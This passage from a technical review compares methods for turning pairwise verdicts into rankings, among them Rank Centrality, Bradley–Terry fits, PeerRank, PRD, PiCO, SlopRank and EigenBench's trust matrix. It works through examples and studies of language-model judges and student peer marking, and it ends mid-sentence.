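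The last column uses row normalisation, as in a trust matrix, which divides each row by its own sum instead of by the same d. The walk then puts Q first and ranks S, the weakest model, above R. Each row lists a model's losses, so dividing it by its sum removes the information about how often the model loses. Model R lost 5 of its 20 comparisons and S lost 31 of its 40, yet the walk now leaves both at every step. In a trust matrix, row normalisation only removes the number of verdicts a judge cast, which is what we want.

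Negahban and colleagues saw the effect in simulations with 400 items. As they increased the number of comparisons per pair, the error of Rank Centrality shrank towards zero. The error did not shrink towards zero for win rates or for several similar walks that Dwork and colleagues had proposed in 2001, including a row-normalised one.

Sports schedules are unequal in a similar way. Sixteen national cricket teams played 362 one-day matches in 2012. England and Scotland each won 60% of their matches, but England played 60 and Scotland played 15. Rank Centrality, which gives more credit for beating stronger opponents, put England third and Scotland twelfth.

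The method is less reliable for candidates with very few comparisons. In the 2002 NASCAR racing season, it ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, although each had entered only one of the 36 races. Negahban and colleagues therefore add a few imaginary wins to both sides of every pair, which pulls each side's share of wins towards one half. With three added to each side, Jones and Pruett fell to eleventh and twelfth, and the top two places went to drivers who had entered every race. The imaginary wins also link candidates that no chain of real comparisons connects, much as damping does in EigenTrust.

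### How many comparisons each method needs

Counting wins works well when pairs are chosen at random and each pair is equally likely to be compared. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and Wainwright (2015) define an item's true score as its probability of beating an item picked at random. They assume nothing else about who beats whom. Let n be the number of items and c the average number of comparisons per item. If the top k items lead the rest by at least 8√(log n / c), counting wins identifies them with near certainty. If the lead is below a seventh of √(log n / c), every method has cases in which it fails at least one time in seven. So no method can reduce the lead that counting needs by more than a constant factor, though that constant is large. With 20 models and 1,000 comparisons each, the guarantee for counting requires a lead of 44 percentage points.

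Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with Spectral MLE, which combines an eigenvector method with maximum likelihood, in simulations with 500 items. Both methods found the top items every time on data from the Bradley–Terry model. When the verdicts came from two groups of people with opposite preferences, counting still found them every time, but Spectral MLE often failed. Counting's advantage is partly a matter of definition, because the top items were defined by their average win probability, which counting estimates.

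These guarantees assume that every pair has the same chance of each comparison. Shah and Wainwright leave open what happens when only specific pairs meet, as in the table above. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, by Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), covers a schedule that is harder for counting. The schedule picks pairs at random, compares each chosen pair many times and never compares the others, so a candidate may draw an unusually weak set of opponents. They proved that Rank Centrality and a form of maximum likelihood each find the top K items with about n log n / Δ² comparisons, where Δ is the gap in strength between the Kth and (K+1)th strongest items, divided by the greatest strength. No method can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

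The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the random pairs are numerous enough to connect all the items, and that the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest stays bounded as items join. Chen, Fan and colleagues leave more general schedules open. Negahban and colleagues do have a bound for any connected schedule, once each pair that meets does so often enough. The relative error of the scores is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

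b^(5/2) × (κ/ξ) × √(log n / (k d))

Here b is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest, k is the number of comparisons per pair, d is again the largest number of opponents any candidate has, and κ is the ratio of d to the smallest number. The remaining quantity, ξ, measures how quickly a random walk from opponent to opponent spreads over all the candidates. It is close to zero when the candidates form groups that rarely meet, so an evaluator who can choose the pairs should avoid creating such groups.

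Constant factors still matter to anyone paying for verdicts. Chen, Gao and Zhang worked them out for random pairs in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020) and found that maximum likelihood achieves the best possible constant. The eigenvector method needs more comparisons unless all the strengths are practically equal, and its disadvantage eventually grows exponentially with the range of log strengths. This fits the Ann and Ben example, where Rank Centrality's scores depended on details of the results that carry no information under the model.

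Earlier simulations had not shown the difference. Chen, Fan and colleagues had tested top-K ranking on items with only two levels of strength, close together, where the constants agree. Chen, Gao and Zhang gave 200 items a wider spread of strengths, and maximum likelihood consistently did better. But their strongest item was about 22,000 times as strong as the weakest, or some 1,700 Elo points apart. Negahban and colleagues, whose simulations centred on a tenfold range (400 points), found almost no difference between the two methods' errors. For models within a few hundred points of one another, the choice of method probably matters little.

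### Schedules for language-model judges

Some popular tests of language models have very unequal schedules. AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, compares every model with a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, any baseline would give the same ranking, because a stronger model would have a better chance against every opponent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tried each of 20 models as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank under every baseline, though an average of 61% kept the same rank between any two baselines.

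A judge's verdicts can be non-transitive. It may prefer model A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions for three models of clearly different quality, and on 8.5% for three similar ones. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the share was between 20% and 23% regardless of the models. Much of this came from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even where swapping the answers' order never changed its preference.

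The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, but smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should then also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

To address this, Xu and colleagues compared all 190 pairs of models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4% after a correction for answer length. Because they compared every pair equally often, average win rates would have given the same order as the fitted strengths, so the gain came from comparing all the pairs rather than from the Bradley–Terry model.

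Xu and colleagues' alternative matches a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. In a field of 20, it needs about 5 opponents instead of 19, and the rankings were almost as good. But strong models then meet mostly strong opponents, so their win rates understate their strength. Fitted strengths are therefore more useful with this method than when every model meets every other.

Another way to deal with cycles is to discard the questions that produce them. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had GPT-5 and the smaller M-Prometheus-14B judge all 190 pairs among 20 models on 80 questions and four paraphrases of each. Questions whose verdicts contained more short cycles gave rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. They then kept only the half of the questions and paraphrases with the fewest cycles in each subject.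 The average distance to Chatbot Arena's ranking, where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed, fell from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as judge and from 0.083 to 0.070 with M-Prometheus-14B.

Counting wins without the filter came second under both judges, at 0.065 and 0.074. When all models are compared equally often, a more elaborate ranking method adds little. The filter's effects were also uneven, and it gave the best ranking in five of eight subjects with GPT-5 and in four with M-Prometheus-14B.

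### The same verdicts from different judges

All these methods work from a table of contest results that doesn't record who judged. In the three-model example, one set of results that fits the judges' counts has A and B tying 30 to 30, A beating C 36 to 24, and B beating C 42 to 18. From these results, Rank Centrality gives A 0.372, B 0.417 and C 0.211. B comes first, as it does by win rate, but A comes first by trust score.

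Now suppose that judges B and C had cast each other's verdicts. The table of contests would be the same, and so would the win rates, fitted strengths and Rank Centrality scores. But the trust scores would change to 0.333 for A, 0.417 for B and 0.250 for C. Every pair met equally often in this example, so Rank Centrality had no unequal schedule to correct, and it cannot correct for unequal judges. A trust matrix made from raw win counts has the opposite weakness, since a judge's row gives too high a score to any candidate that the judge compared only with weak ones. EigenBench largely avoids this by building its rows from fitted Bradley–Terry strengths.

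## Peer marking by students and by language models: PeerRank, PRD and PiCO

Teachers had to deal with judges of unequal skill long before AI evaluators did. A massive open online course (MOOC) can have thousands of students and one instructor, so students mark one another's essays, and the course has to combine the few marks each essay receives into a grade. Most peer-assessment systems treat all markers as equally credible and take the mean or median, according to *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022). *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment* (Walsh, 2014) proposed weighting each mark by the grade of the student who gave it, since students who know the subject should also be better at marking it. Two later systems, PRD and PiCO, applied this idea to language models.

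### PeerRank

Let A_ij be the mark, from 0 to 1, that student j gives to student i's work. Markers are the columns here, whereas judges are the rows of a trust matrix. Each student's grade X_i starts as the average of the marks received, and every round then updates it:

X_i ← (1 − α) X_i + α × (Σ_j X_j A_ij) / (Σ_j X_j)

The fraction is the student's average mark, weighted by the markers' current grades. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a grade moves in each round and mainly affects how fast the grades converge. Unlike damping, it adds no outside trust.

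When the grades stop changing, each grade equals the weighted average of the marks received. In matrix notation this is AX = λX, where A is the table of marks, X is the vector of grades and λ is the sum of the grades. So X is an eigenvector of A whose entries add up to the eigenvalue.

This scaling keeps the grades on the markers' own scale. If every marker gives an essay 0.7, its grade is 0.7 whatever the weights are. Row normalisation would lose the absolute level of the marks. PeerRank does not need it because no mark can exceed 1 and a marker's weight depends only on the marker's own grade.

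Here is an invented class of three, in which students also mark their own essays:

| Essay by | Mark from Dora | Mark from Emil | Mark from Finn | Average | PeerRank grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Emil | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.733 | 0.709 |
| Finn | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.457 |

Emil has the best average because Finn marked him highly. But Finn's own essay earned the lowest marks, so his marking gets 24% of the weight instead of a third, and Dora overtakes Emil.

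In one of the simple cases Walsh used to check the rule, good students give full marks to good students and zero to bad ones, while bad students give everyone full marks. Walsh writes that the bad students' grades then fall to zero, but this holds only if they make up no more than half of the class. With three good students and seven bad ones, the bad students' grades settle at 1 − 3/7, or 0.57, because the bad students' marks keep more than half of the weight. Walsh also notes that a higher mark can lower the grade of the student who receives it, if more of that student's support then comes from poor markers.

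### A bonus for accurate marking

Nothing in the basic rule encourages students to mark carefully. Walsh's generalised PeerRank therefore adds a bonus:

X_i ← (1 − α − β) X_i + α × (Σ_j X_j A_ij) / (Σ_j X_j) + (β/m) × Σ_j (1 − |A_ji − X_j|)

Here m is the number of students, and the last term measures how close the marks given by student i are to the current grades of the students being marked. This term rewards agreement with the group, so it rewards accuracy only if the group is right. Walsh therefore recommends the method for subjects with objective answers. EigenBench also assumes that the group is right, but about traits such as kindness.

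The evidence in Walsh's paper comes from simulations of the generalised rule, with α and β both set to 0.1. In most of them, ten students mark one another out of 10. A student with a true grade of 72% marks each of ten questions correctly with probability 0.72, so better students are better markers by assumption. When true grades clustered above about 65%, the rule's typical error was at most 4 percentage points, while the plain average's was mostly above 10. With a class mean of 70%, the rule's error was at most half the plain average's in classes of five or more students, and less than a third of it in classes of ten to twenty.

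The plain average did at least as well when true grades clustered below about 60% or were spread very widely, for example evenly from below 20% to 100%.

The bonus probably explains most of the generalised rule's advantage over averaging. Suppose that every student's true grade is 70%. On average, a marker then credits 4.9 of a student's seven right answers and, by mistake, 0.9 of the three wrong ones, which makes 5.8 out of 10. The average mark is therefore about 58%, and so is any weighted average, including basic PeerRank. The bonus raises everyone's grade, and with Walsh's settings the grades settle at about 71%. If the true grades are 60%, the same calculation gives 52% for the average and about 67% for the generalised rule. The average is then about 8 points too low and the generalised rule about 7 points too high, which fits Walsh's finding that the rule's advantage begins at about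 that point. Walsh notes that averaging underestimates the grades but did not run the basic rule, so the simulations provide no evidence that weighting markers by their grades helps.

### Do better students mark better?

Real courses suggest that better students are more reliable markers, but only slightly. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) analysed 63,199 peer marks from two runs of a Coursera course on designing user interfaces. Students with higher grades generally marked more reliably, but the very best students were less accurate than those just below them.

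Piech and colleagues then estimated each marker's bias, a general tendency to mark high or low, and corrected for it. Compared with Coursera's practice of taking the median of four marks, this reduced the typical error from 7.95 to 5.42 percentage points in the first run and from 6.43 to 4.84 in the second. Also letting a marker's reliability depend on the marker's own grade reduced the errors only slightly more, to 5.30 and 4.73. These comparisons used a few selected submissions that students had marked 160 times each on average, and took the mean of those marks as the correct grade. Mistakes that most students share would therefore not show up as errors.

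Most of that gain isn't available to systems based on pairwise verdicts. A judge that picks the better of two answers can't be lenient or strict overall, so there is no such bias to correct. Judges can still differ in reliability, but weighting them by grade to account for this added little.

The link was weaker still in a compulsory algorithms course with 219 students at the University of Hamburg. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2015) compared the marks students gave with those of teaching assistants. The correlation between students' homework grades and the size of their marking errors was −0.10. Students did their homework in groups of up to three, which blurs individual ability, but even for individual exam grades the correlation was only −0.28.

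Sajjadi and colleagues tried several methods, including some that estimate each marker's reliability, but none gave a satisfactory improvement on the plain mean. Adding exam grades to one of these models helped only marginally. On artificial data, the same models had easily beaten the mean. One reason for the difference is that real markers made the same mistakes as one another. In some cases, many of them overlooked an error and gave a wrong solution full marks. Reweighting can't do much when most of the markers are wrong. Sajjadi and colleagues suggest that peer marking might work better where marking is a matter of taste.

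García-Martínez, Cerezo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights*, tested PeerRank itself on 91 essays from an online philosophy course. Three students marked each essay, and so did the instructor. These were the correlations with the instructor's marks:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.517 |
| PeerRank | 0.513 |
| Generalised PeerRank | 0.381 |
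| Mean weighted by markers' quiz scores | 0.740 |

PeerRank did no better than the mean, and the bonus for agreement made it worse. Weighting the markers by their scores on the course's multiple-choice quizzes helped a great deal. These results may mean that knowledgeable students mark better, but that three marks from classmates are a poor measure of how much a student knows. However, the gain from quiz weighting is surprisingly large for weights that only shift influence among three markers, and it comes from a single course.

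Language models don't tire, so each one can make many more than three judgments. When every model judges every pair of answers to every question, the scores used as weights are based on hundreds of verdicts.

### PRD: win rates as weights

*PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023), short for "peer rank and discussion", adapts PeerRank to language models. The ranking part keeps PeerRank's circular weighting but replaces marks with pairwise verdicts. In the discussion part, two judges exchange arguments about a single pair of answers.

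For each judge, PRD computes every candidate's win rate. It then averages these win rates over the judges, who start with equal weights. These averages determine the judges' weights for the next round, and the procedure repeats until the weights converge.

If the new weights were just the win rates divided by their sum, this would be power iteration on a trust matrix. When every pair of n candidates meets equally often, the win rates that one judge awards add up to n/2, because each comparison produces one win. Dividing a judge's row by n/2 therefore turns it into shares of trust, and each round would multiply the current weights by the trust matrix.

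But PRD adds a step. Before dividing by the sum, it subtracts the lowest win rate from all of them and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The leading model then has the value 1 and the last one has 0. This min–max scaling takes all influence away from whichever model is in last place, however close behind it is. In the three-model example from the first section, it makes a large difference:

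| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's weight, ordinary trust score | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.213 |
| Judge's weight, PRD | 0.709 | 0.291 | 0 |
| Win rate with equal weights | 55% | 60% | 35% |
| Win rate with trust scores as weights | 62% | 56% | 32% |
| Win rate with PRD's weights | 75% | 47% | 28% |

Both methods put A ahead of B, but A leads by 6 percentage points with the trust scores and by 28 with PRD's weights, because PRD gives judge C a weight of zero.

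With the extra step, the final scores can also depend on the starting weights. Suppose there are only two models and each prefers its own answers, the first 62% of the time and the second 60%. With equal weights, the first model wins 51% of the comparisons. Min–max scaling turns 51% and 49% into weights of 1 and 0, so the first model becomes the only judge and its score becomes 62%. If the second model had started with 60% of the weight, it would have become the only judge instead. The first model's ordinary trust score is 0.513 from any starting weights. Li and colleagues adapt a proof from Walsh to show that their method converges, but they leave out the min–max step.

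They tested PRD in 2023 on 80 open-ended questions, with five models of that time as both judges and candidates. Human annotators compared the same answers. The candidates' win rates were as follows:

| Candidate | GPT-4 as only judge | All judges, equal weights | All judges, PRD's weights | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 74.9% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude | 70.9% | 66.2% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
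| Vicuna-13B | 34.0% | 39.3% | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 34.6% | 31.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 24.5% | 32.0% | 29.0% | 28.6% |

Equal weights already ranked the models in the same order as people did, so PRD's weights could not improve the ranking, but they did bring the win rates closer to the human ones. The average gap was 4.0 percentage points with equal weights and 1.5 with PRD's. GPT-4 alone had a gap of 3.4 points and put GPT-3.5 narrowly ahead of Vicuna-13B.

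Li and colleagues partly attribute GPT-4's low win rate under equal weights to judges' preference for their own answers. Judges that often guess would have a similar effect, because guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%. Either way, giving more weight to the better judges spreads the win rates out.

GPT-4 received 48.8% of the final weight and Claude 37.7%, which left less than 14% for the other three models. Much of this inequality comes from min–max scaling. Dividing the same win rates by their sum would give GPT-4 32%, Claude 27%, and PaLM-2 12% instead of zero.

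On individual pairs of answers, the weighted panel agreed with the human majority 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4. This doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because there is no figure for the same panel with equal weights. In the close contest between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, where that figure is available, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 35.0% of the questions, the panel with equal weights on 43.75%, and the weighted panel on 46.25%. Most of that gain came from having more judges, and the weights added the equivalent of two questions out of 80.

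Weighting did correct the order in a smaller test with Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Zephyr. People rated Vicuna 58 Elo points above Zephyr. The judges put Zephyr 11 points ahead with equal weights and Vicuna 4 points ahead with PRD's weights. A 4-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of comparisons, so this is very weak support for weighting.

In peer judging of this kind, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the number of verdicts grows with the cube. To reduce the number of verdicts, Li and colleagues suggest letting only the current top few models judge.

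### PiCO: weights that match the scores

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PICO*, start from what they call the consistency assumption, that models whose answers other models prefer are also better at judging answers. In their system, five randomly chosen models judge each pair of answers, and no model judges its own. A candidate's score is the weighted number of its wins:

G_j = Σ (wins of j under judge s) × w_s

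PRD computes the weights w from the scores by a fixed formula. PiCO starts with random weights and adjusts them to maximize their correlation with the scores, using no human labels.

The eigenvector from the first section satisfies this criterion perfectly, because its scores and weights are the same numbers. Other solutions do too, because adding a constant to all the weights doesn't change the correlation. For example, the correlation is perfect under equal-weight damping, which gives every judge a fixed basic weight plus an amount proportional to its score. It is also perfect for PRD's final weights, since min–max scaling only subtracts a constant and rescales.

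These solutions can rank the models differently. In the three-model example, judge weights of 0.347, 0.351 and 0.302 for A, B and C produce scores of 0.379, 0.393 and 0.228. The correlation between weights and scores is exactly 1, but B ranks first, whereas the trust scores put A first. The consistency assumption, stated as a correlation, therefore doesn't determine how unequal the weights should be, and in this example the ranking depends on how unequal they are. PiCO replaces the simple count of wins with an Elo-style formula, which may narrow the range of solutions. Ning and colleagues repeated the optimisation 1,000 times with different random seeds and report that it was stable.

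PiCO also removes weak judges. After fitting the weights, it drops the lowest-scoring model from the panel, but keeps it in the ranking, and fits the weights again. It repeats this until about 60% of the judges are gone. Ning and colleagues chose this threshold because the optimisation's own error measure was lowest there on all three of their datasets. The same five of the 15 models remained as judges in all their published rankings.

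The 15 models were mostly small open ones, and the best known was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ning and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with human rankings from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench (a set of 80 questions) and AlpacaEval. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order. One of the paper's tables swaps the names of Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, so the figures here follow the naming in its other tables.

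| Judges' weights | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for the worst models | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Equal | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Highest for the best models | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| PRD | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The first and third rows use weights that Ning and colleagues set by hand from the human ranking, falling evenly from 1 to 0. They cite the third row as support for the consistency assumption, and it does improve on equal weights, as the assumption predicts. But the improvement is only 0.01 to 0.02, compared with PiCO's 0.07 to 0.16, even though the third row's weights come from the ranking that the method is meant to recover.

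The removal of weak judges is the obvious candidate for explaining most of that, since a slight preference for good judges can't. PiCO's row includes this step, and Ning and colleagues found that rankings generally improved as they removed more judges. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing judges from the effects of the learned weights or the Elo-style scoring. It would have been useful to include a panel of the best five or six models with equal weights.

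A single good judge did at least as well as PiCO. Of the 105 pairs that fifteen models form, PiCO put 12 in the wrong order on Chatbot Arena, 14.5 on MT-Bench (an average over several runs) and 17 on AlpacaEval. GPT-3.5-Turbo, judging alone, got 11, 12 and 16 wrong. The average single judge from the pool got between 33 and 39 wrong. PiCO came close to the best judge without anyone having to identify that judge in advance. This advantage matters less if an evaluator already knows of a judge that is clearly stronger than the candidates.

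Ning and colleagues also report that the learned weights reduce the judges' bias towards their own answers. They measure this bias as the difference between a model's win rate against a rival when the model itself judges and when the rival judges, with each rate multiplied by the judge's weight. Small weights shrink the difference automatically, so this measure can't show whether the final ranking is fairer.

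### SlopRank

Damping makes scores more equal, whereas PRD's min–max scaling spreads them out. SlopRank, a small open-source tool, has models rate one another's answers from 1 to 10 and runs PageRank on the ratings. PyPI's *SlopRank* page shows a 2025 run with seven models and 37 prompts, in which GPT-5 came first with 0.168 and Hermes 4 405B last with 0.126. Equal scores would be 0.143. The page doesn't give the damping, but the tool uses the NetworkX software library, whose *pagerank* function applies equal-weight damping of 15% by default. If SlopRank keeps that default, the scores without damping would run from roughly 0.123 to 0.172, so damping explains little of why they are so close. The rating scale probably explains more. A judge that gives one model 9 and another 7 divides its trust between them almost evenly, even if it would prefer the first model's answer every time in a direct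 comparison.

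## EigenBench: how the trust matrix is built

PRD, PiCO and SlopRank fill their tables by counting wins or collecting marks. EigenBench, which Chang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses fitted Bradley–Terry strengths instead. Its Bradley–Terry model allows for ties and for disagreement among judges about what a trait such as kindness involves. The resulting rows are more unequal than rows built from win counts, which can change a ranking even if every judge has the same weight.

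### Models, constitution and scenarios

An EigenBench run needs at least three models. A model can be a language model with a persona, such as an assistant guided by Taoism, and it keeps that persona when it judges.

The judges apply a constitution, a written list of criteria. The constitution for kindness has eight criteria. One favours the answer that considers everyone affected, and another favours real caring over a show of it. Chang and colleagues also prepared constitutions for conservatism and for deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature for its own sake. GPT-4.1 turned ten principles by the American conservative writer Russell Kirk into the criteria for conservatism.

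The scenarios are mostly questions from the internet forum r/AskReddit, from the purpose of life to how captured soldiers might pass the time. Some runs use opening messages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations between volunteers and chatbots, or moral dilemmas from the AIRiskDilemmas set. In one dilemma, an AI that helps run a power grid finds that another AI has been misreporting its efficiency, and must decide whether to expose it.

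Only the judges see the constitution. A candidate receives the scenario, its persona if it has one, and an instruction to answer in character without mentioning that it is an AI. EigenBench therefore measures how models behave without being told the criteria. A model gets no credit for being able to write a kinder answer on request if it doesn't do so by default.

### Reflection before each verdict

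The judge first reads one answer and the constitution, then writes a reflection on how well the answer fits the constitution. It does the same for the other answer in a separate call. In a third call, it sees both answers and both reflections and decides which answer is better, with ties allowed. To get more data from each call, the judge can give a separate verdict on every criterion, so one comparison on kindness yields eight verdicts.

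Chang and colleagues tested the separate reflections with five small models as judges. In the control condition, the judge reflected on both answers and gave its verdict in a single call. Neither condition allowed ties. In the table below, a contradiction means the judge chose the same position, first or second, after the answers were swapped. A cycle means the judge preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

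| Judge | Contradictions, single call | Contradictions, separate reflections | Cycles, single call | Cycles, separate reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 28% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 27% | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| Average | 32% | 21% | 9% | 4% |

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself 50% of the time and produce cycles 25% of the time. Separate reflections cut contradictions by about a third and cycles by more than half. These two improvements overlap because the cycle measure uses verdicts in which each of the three answers appears first once and second once, so a judge that always chose the first answer would produce a cycle every time.

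The reflections didn't reduce every bias. GPT-4o Mini mostly favoured the second answer without them and the first answer with them. More consistent verdicts also aren't necessarily more accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares locally run judges with human raters and reports a clear difference between how stable a judge's scores are and how well they agree with people's.

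To deal with the remaining contradictions, EigenBench collects every comparison in both orders. If the judge picks the answer in the same position both times, both verdicts become ties. If it prefers an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, both verdicts stand. A judge that always chose the first answer would have only ties, and its row would give every candidate equal trust. Position bias therefore makes a judge's row less informative, but doesn't favour any candidate.

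A single comparison takes five model calls: two for the answers, two for the reflections and one for the verdict. Chang and colleagues reduce the number of calls by giving one judge a group of answers to the same scenario. With eight models in two groups of four, a scenario takes 8 calls for answers, 8 for reflections and 24 for comparisons in both orders. If each comparison covers eight criteria, those 40 calls produce 192 verdicts.

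The 192 verdicts contain much less information than 192 independent ones would, since they concern only eight answers and involve at most two judges. Similarly, ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard built on EigenBench, warns that its error margins are too narrow when there are few scenarios. It calculates them by resampling individual verdicts, which can't correct for a scenario that happens to suit one model.

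### Lenses and dispositions

EigenBench uses the extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Roger Davidson published in 1970 to allow for ties. Let s_ij be the strength of candidate j in the eyes of judge i. When judge i compares candidates j and k, the model gives these probabilities:

P(j wins) = s_ij / Z

P(k wins) = s_ik / Z

P(tie) = λ_i √(s_ij s_ik) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The tie parameter λ_i measures how readily the judge declares ties. With λ_i = 1 and strengths of 4 and 1, the stronger candidate wins 57% of the time, the weaker one wins 14%, and they tie 29%. Ties are most common when the candidates are equally strong, where their probability is λ_i / (2 + λ_i). In the fit, each tie has the same effect on the strengths as half a win for each side.

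When Chang and colleagues fitted the verdicts of eight language models and seven people together, the tie parameters ranged from 0.37 to 7.54. These values imply that the judge with the lowest parameter would declare a tie between equals 16% of the time, and the judge with the highest would do so 79% of the time. The people had much higher tie parameters than the models.

So far each judge could have its own unrelated set of strengths. EigenBench connects them by giving each candidate a list of d numbers, its disposition v_j, and each judge another list of d numbers, its lens u_i. The strength comes from multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products and taking the exponential:

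s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j)

The disposition describes a candidate's answers in d respects, and the lens describes how much the judge cares about each. Suppose kindness had two aspects, warmth and honesty. Candidate X has the disposition (1.0, 0.2), which is warm but not very honest, and candidate Y has (0.3, 0.8). A judge with the lens (1.5, 0.5) cares mostly about warmth. It gives X a log-strength of 1.6 and Y 0.85, so it favours X by odds of about 2.1 to 1. A judge with the lens (0.5, 1.5) favours Y by about 1.7 to 1.

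The fit doesn't label the dimensions, so anyone reading a plot of the fitted dispositions has to guess what the axes mean. The fitted values also aren't unique, because doubling every lens and halving every disposition leaves all the strengths unchanged, and so does rotating the lenses and dispositions together.

The number of dimensions, d, sets how much the judges can differ. With d = 1, all judges respond to one quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it (or, if a lens is negative, in whether they like it). With d = N, where N is the number of models, the strengths each judge assigns can vary independently of every other judge's. A small d lets the fitted model use other judges' verdicts to fill gaps in one judge's. This can matter in a large population. In a run with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, each judge averaged fewer than six comparisons per pair of candidates.

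Chang and colleagues try several values of d in each experiment and keep the one that best predicts verdicts left out of the fit, which is often d = N. In small populations, d = 2 predicts almost as well, but with 37 models the predictions kept improving until about d = 30. The judges in that run apparently differed in many more ways than a two-dimensional plot could show.

### Is there only one best fit?

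The fitting procedure starts from small random lenses and dispositions and adjusts them step by step to make the observed verdicts more probable. If several trust matrices could fit the verdicts equally well, the scores might depend on the random start, but Chang and colleagues argue in an appendix that this can't happen.

To show that the trust matrix is unique, Chang and colleagues replace the lenses and dispositions with the differences in log-strength that these produce, θ_ijk = u_i · (v_j − v_k). The probabilities and the trust matrix depend only on these differences and the tie parameters. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1929 that the Bradley–Terry model has a unique best fit, so they conclude that the differences, and hence the trust matrix, are unique.

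The appendix gives the tie term as (λ_i/2) exp(θ_ijk), but the model in the main text implies λ_i exp(θ_ijk/2). The slip is harmless because, with the correct term, the log-likelihood is concave in the log-strengths and log λ_i, so it has at most one peak. The peak exists if the verdicts link all the candidates and aren't so one-sided that some strength grows without limit.

The argument holds only if each judge's strengths can vary freely, which requires d to be at least N − 1. That many dimensions are enough because only differences between candidates matter. With a smaller d, the model can produce only some tables of log-strengths, and the average of two such tables may not be among them. A concave function can have several separate peaks on a set like that.

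Here is an example with four models and d = 1. Judges A and B both see strengths of 9, 1, 3 and 3 in candidates A, B, C and D. Judges C and D see strengths of 3, 3, 9 and 1. Nobody declares ties, every judge compares every pair equally often, and the results match the probabilities exactly. A one-dimensional model can reproduce the verdicts of judges A and B and treat the other two judges as indifferent, or it can do the reverse. By symmetry, these two fits are equally good, and a compromise in which all four judges share one ranking fits worse. But they lead to different trust scores:

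| Fit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, matching judges A and B | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| d = 1, matching judges C and D | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| d = 3, matching all judges | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Whether A or C comes first in the one-dimensional fit depends on the random start. Real verdicts will rarely be so symmetrical, but the fitting procedure could still stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The uniqueness argument therefore holds for d = N, which Chang and colleagues often use, but is unproven for d = 2 with more than three models. Anyone using few dimensions can check whether the scores change by refitting from several random starts.

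### The best answer of all

A judge's fitted strengths still have to become a row of trust. Chang and colleagues imagine that the judge sees all N answers to a scenario and picks the best. They assume that candidate j comes first outright with a probability proportional to s_ij, and ties for first with candidate k with a probability proportional to λ_i √(s_ij s_ik). Ties among three or more don't occur. If two answers tie for first, the judge picks one at random, so each gets half of that probability. Candidate j's total is

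s_ij + ½ λ_i Σ_{k≠j} √(s_ij s_ik)

and dividing it by the sum of all the candidates' totals gives the entry T_ij of the trust matrix. It is the probability that judge i would pick j's answer as the best of all. In the rotating judgeship from the first section, each judge would hand over to the author of the answer it liked best.

The previous sections mostly built rows from shares of wins. Best-of-all rows are sharper, meaning that more of the trust goes to the leading candidate. For a judge that sees strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the two kinds of row look like this (ties count as half-wins):

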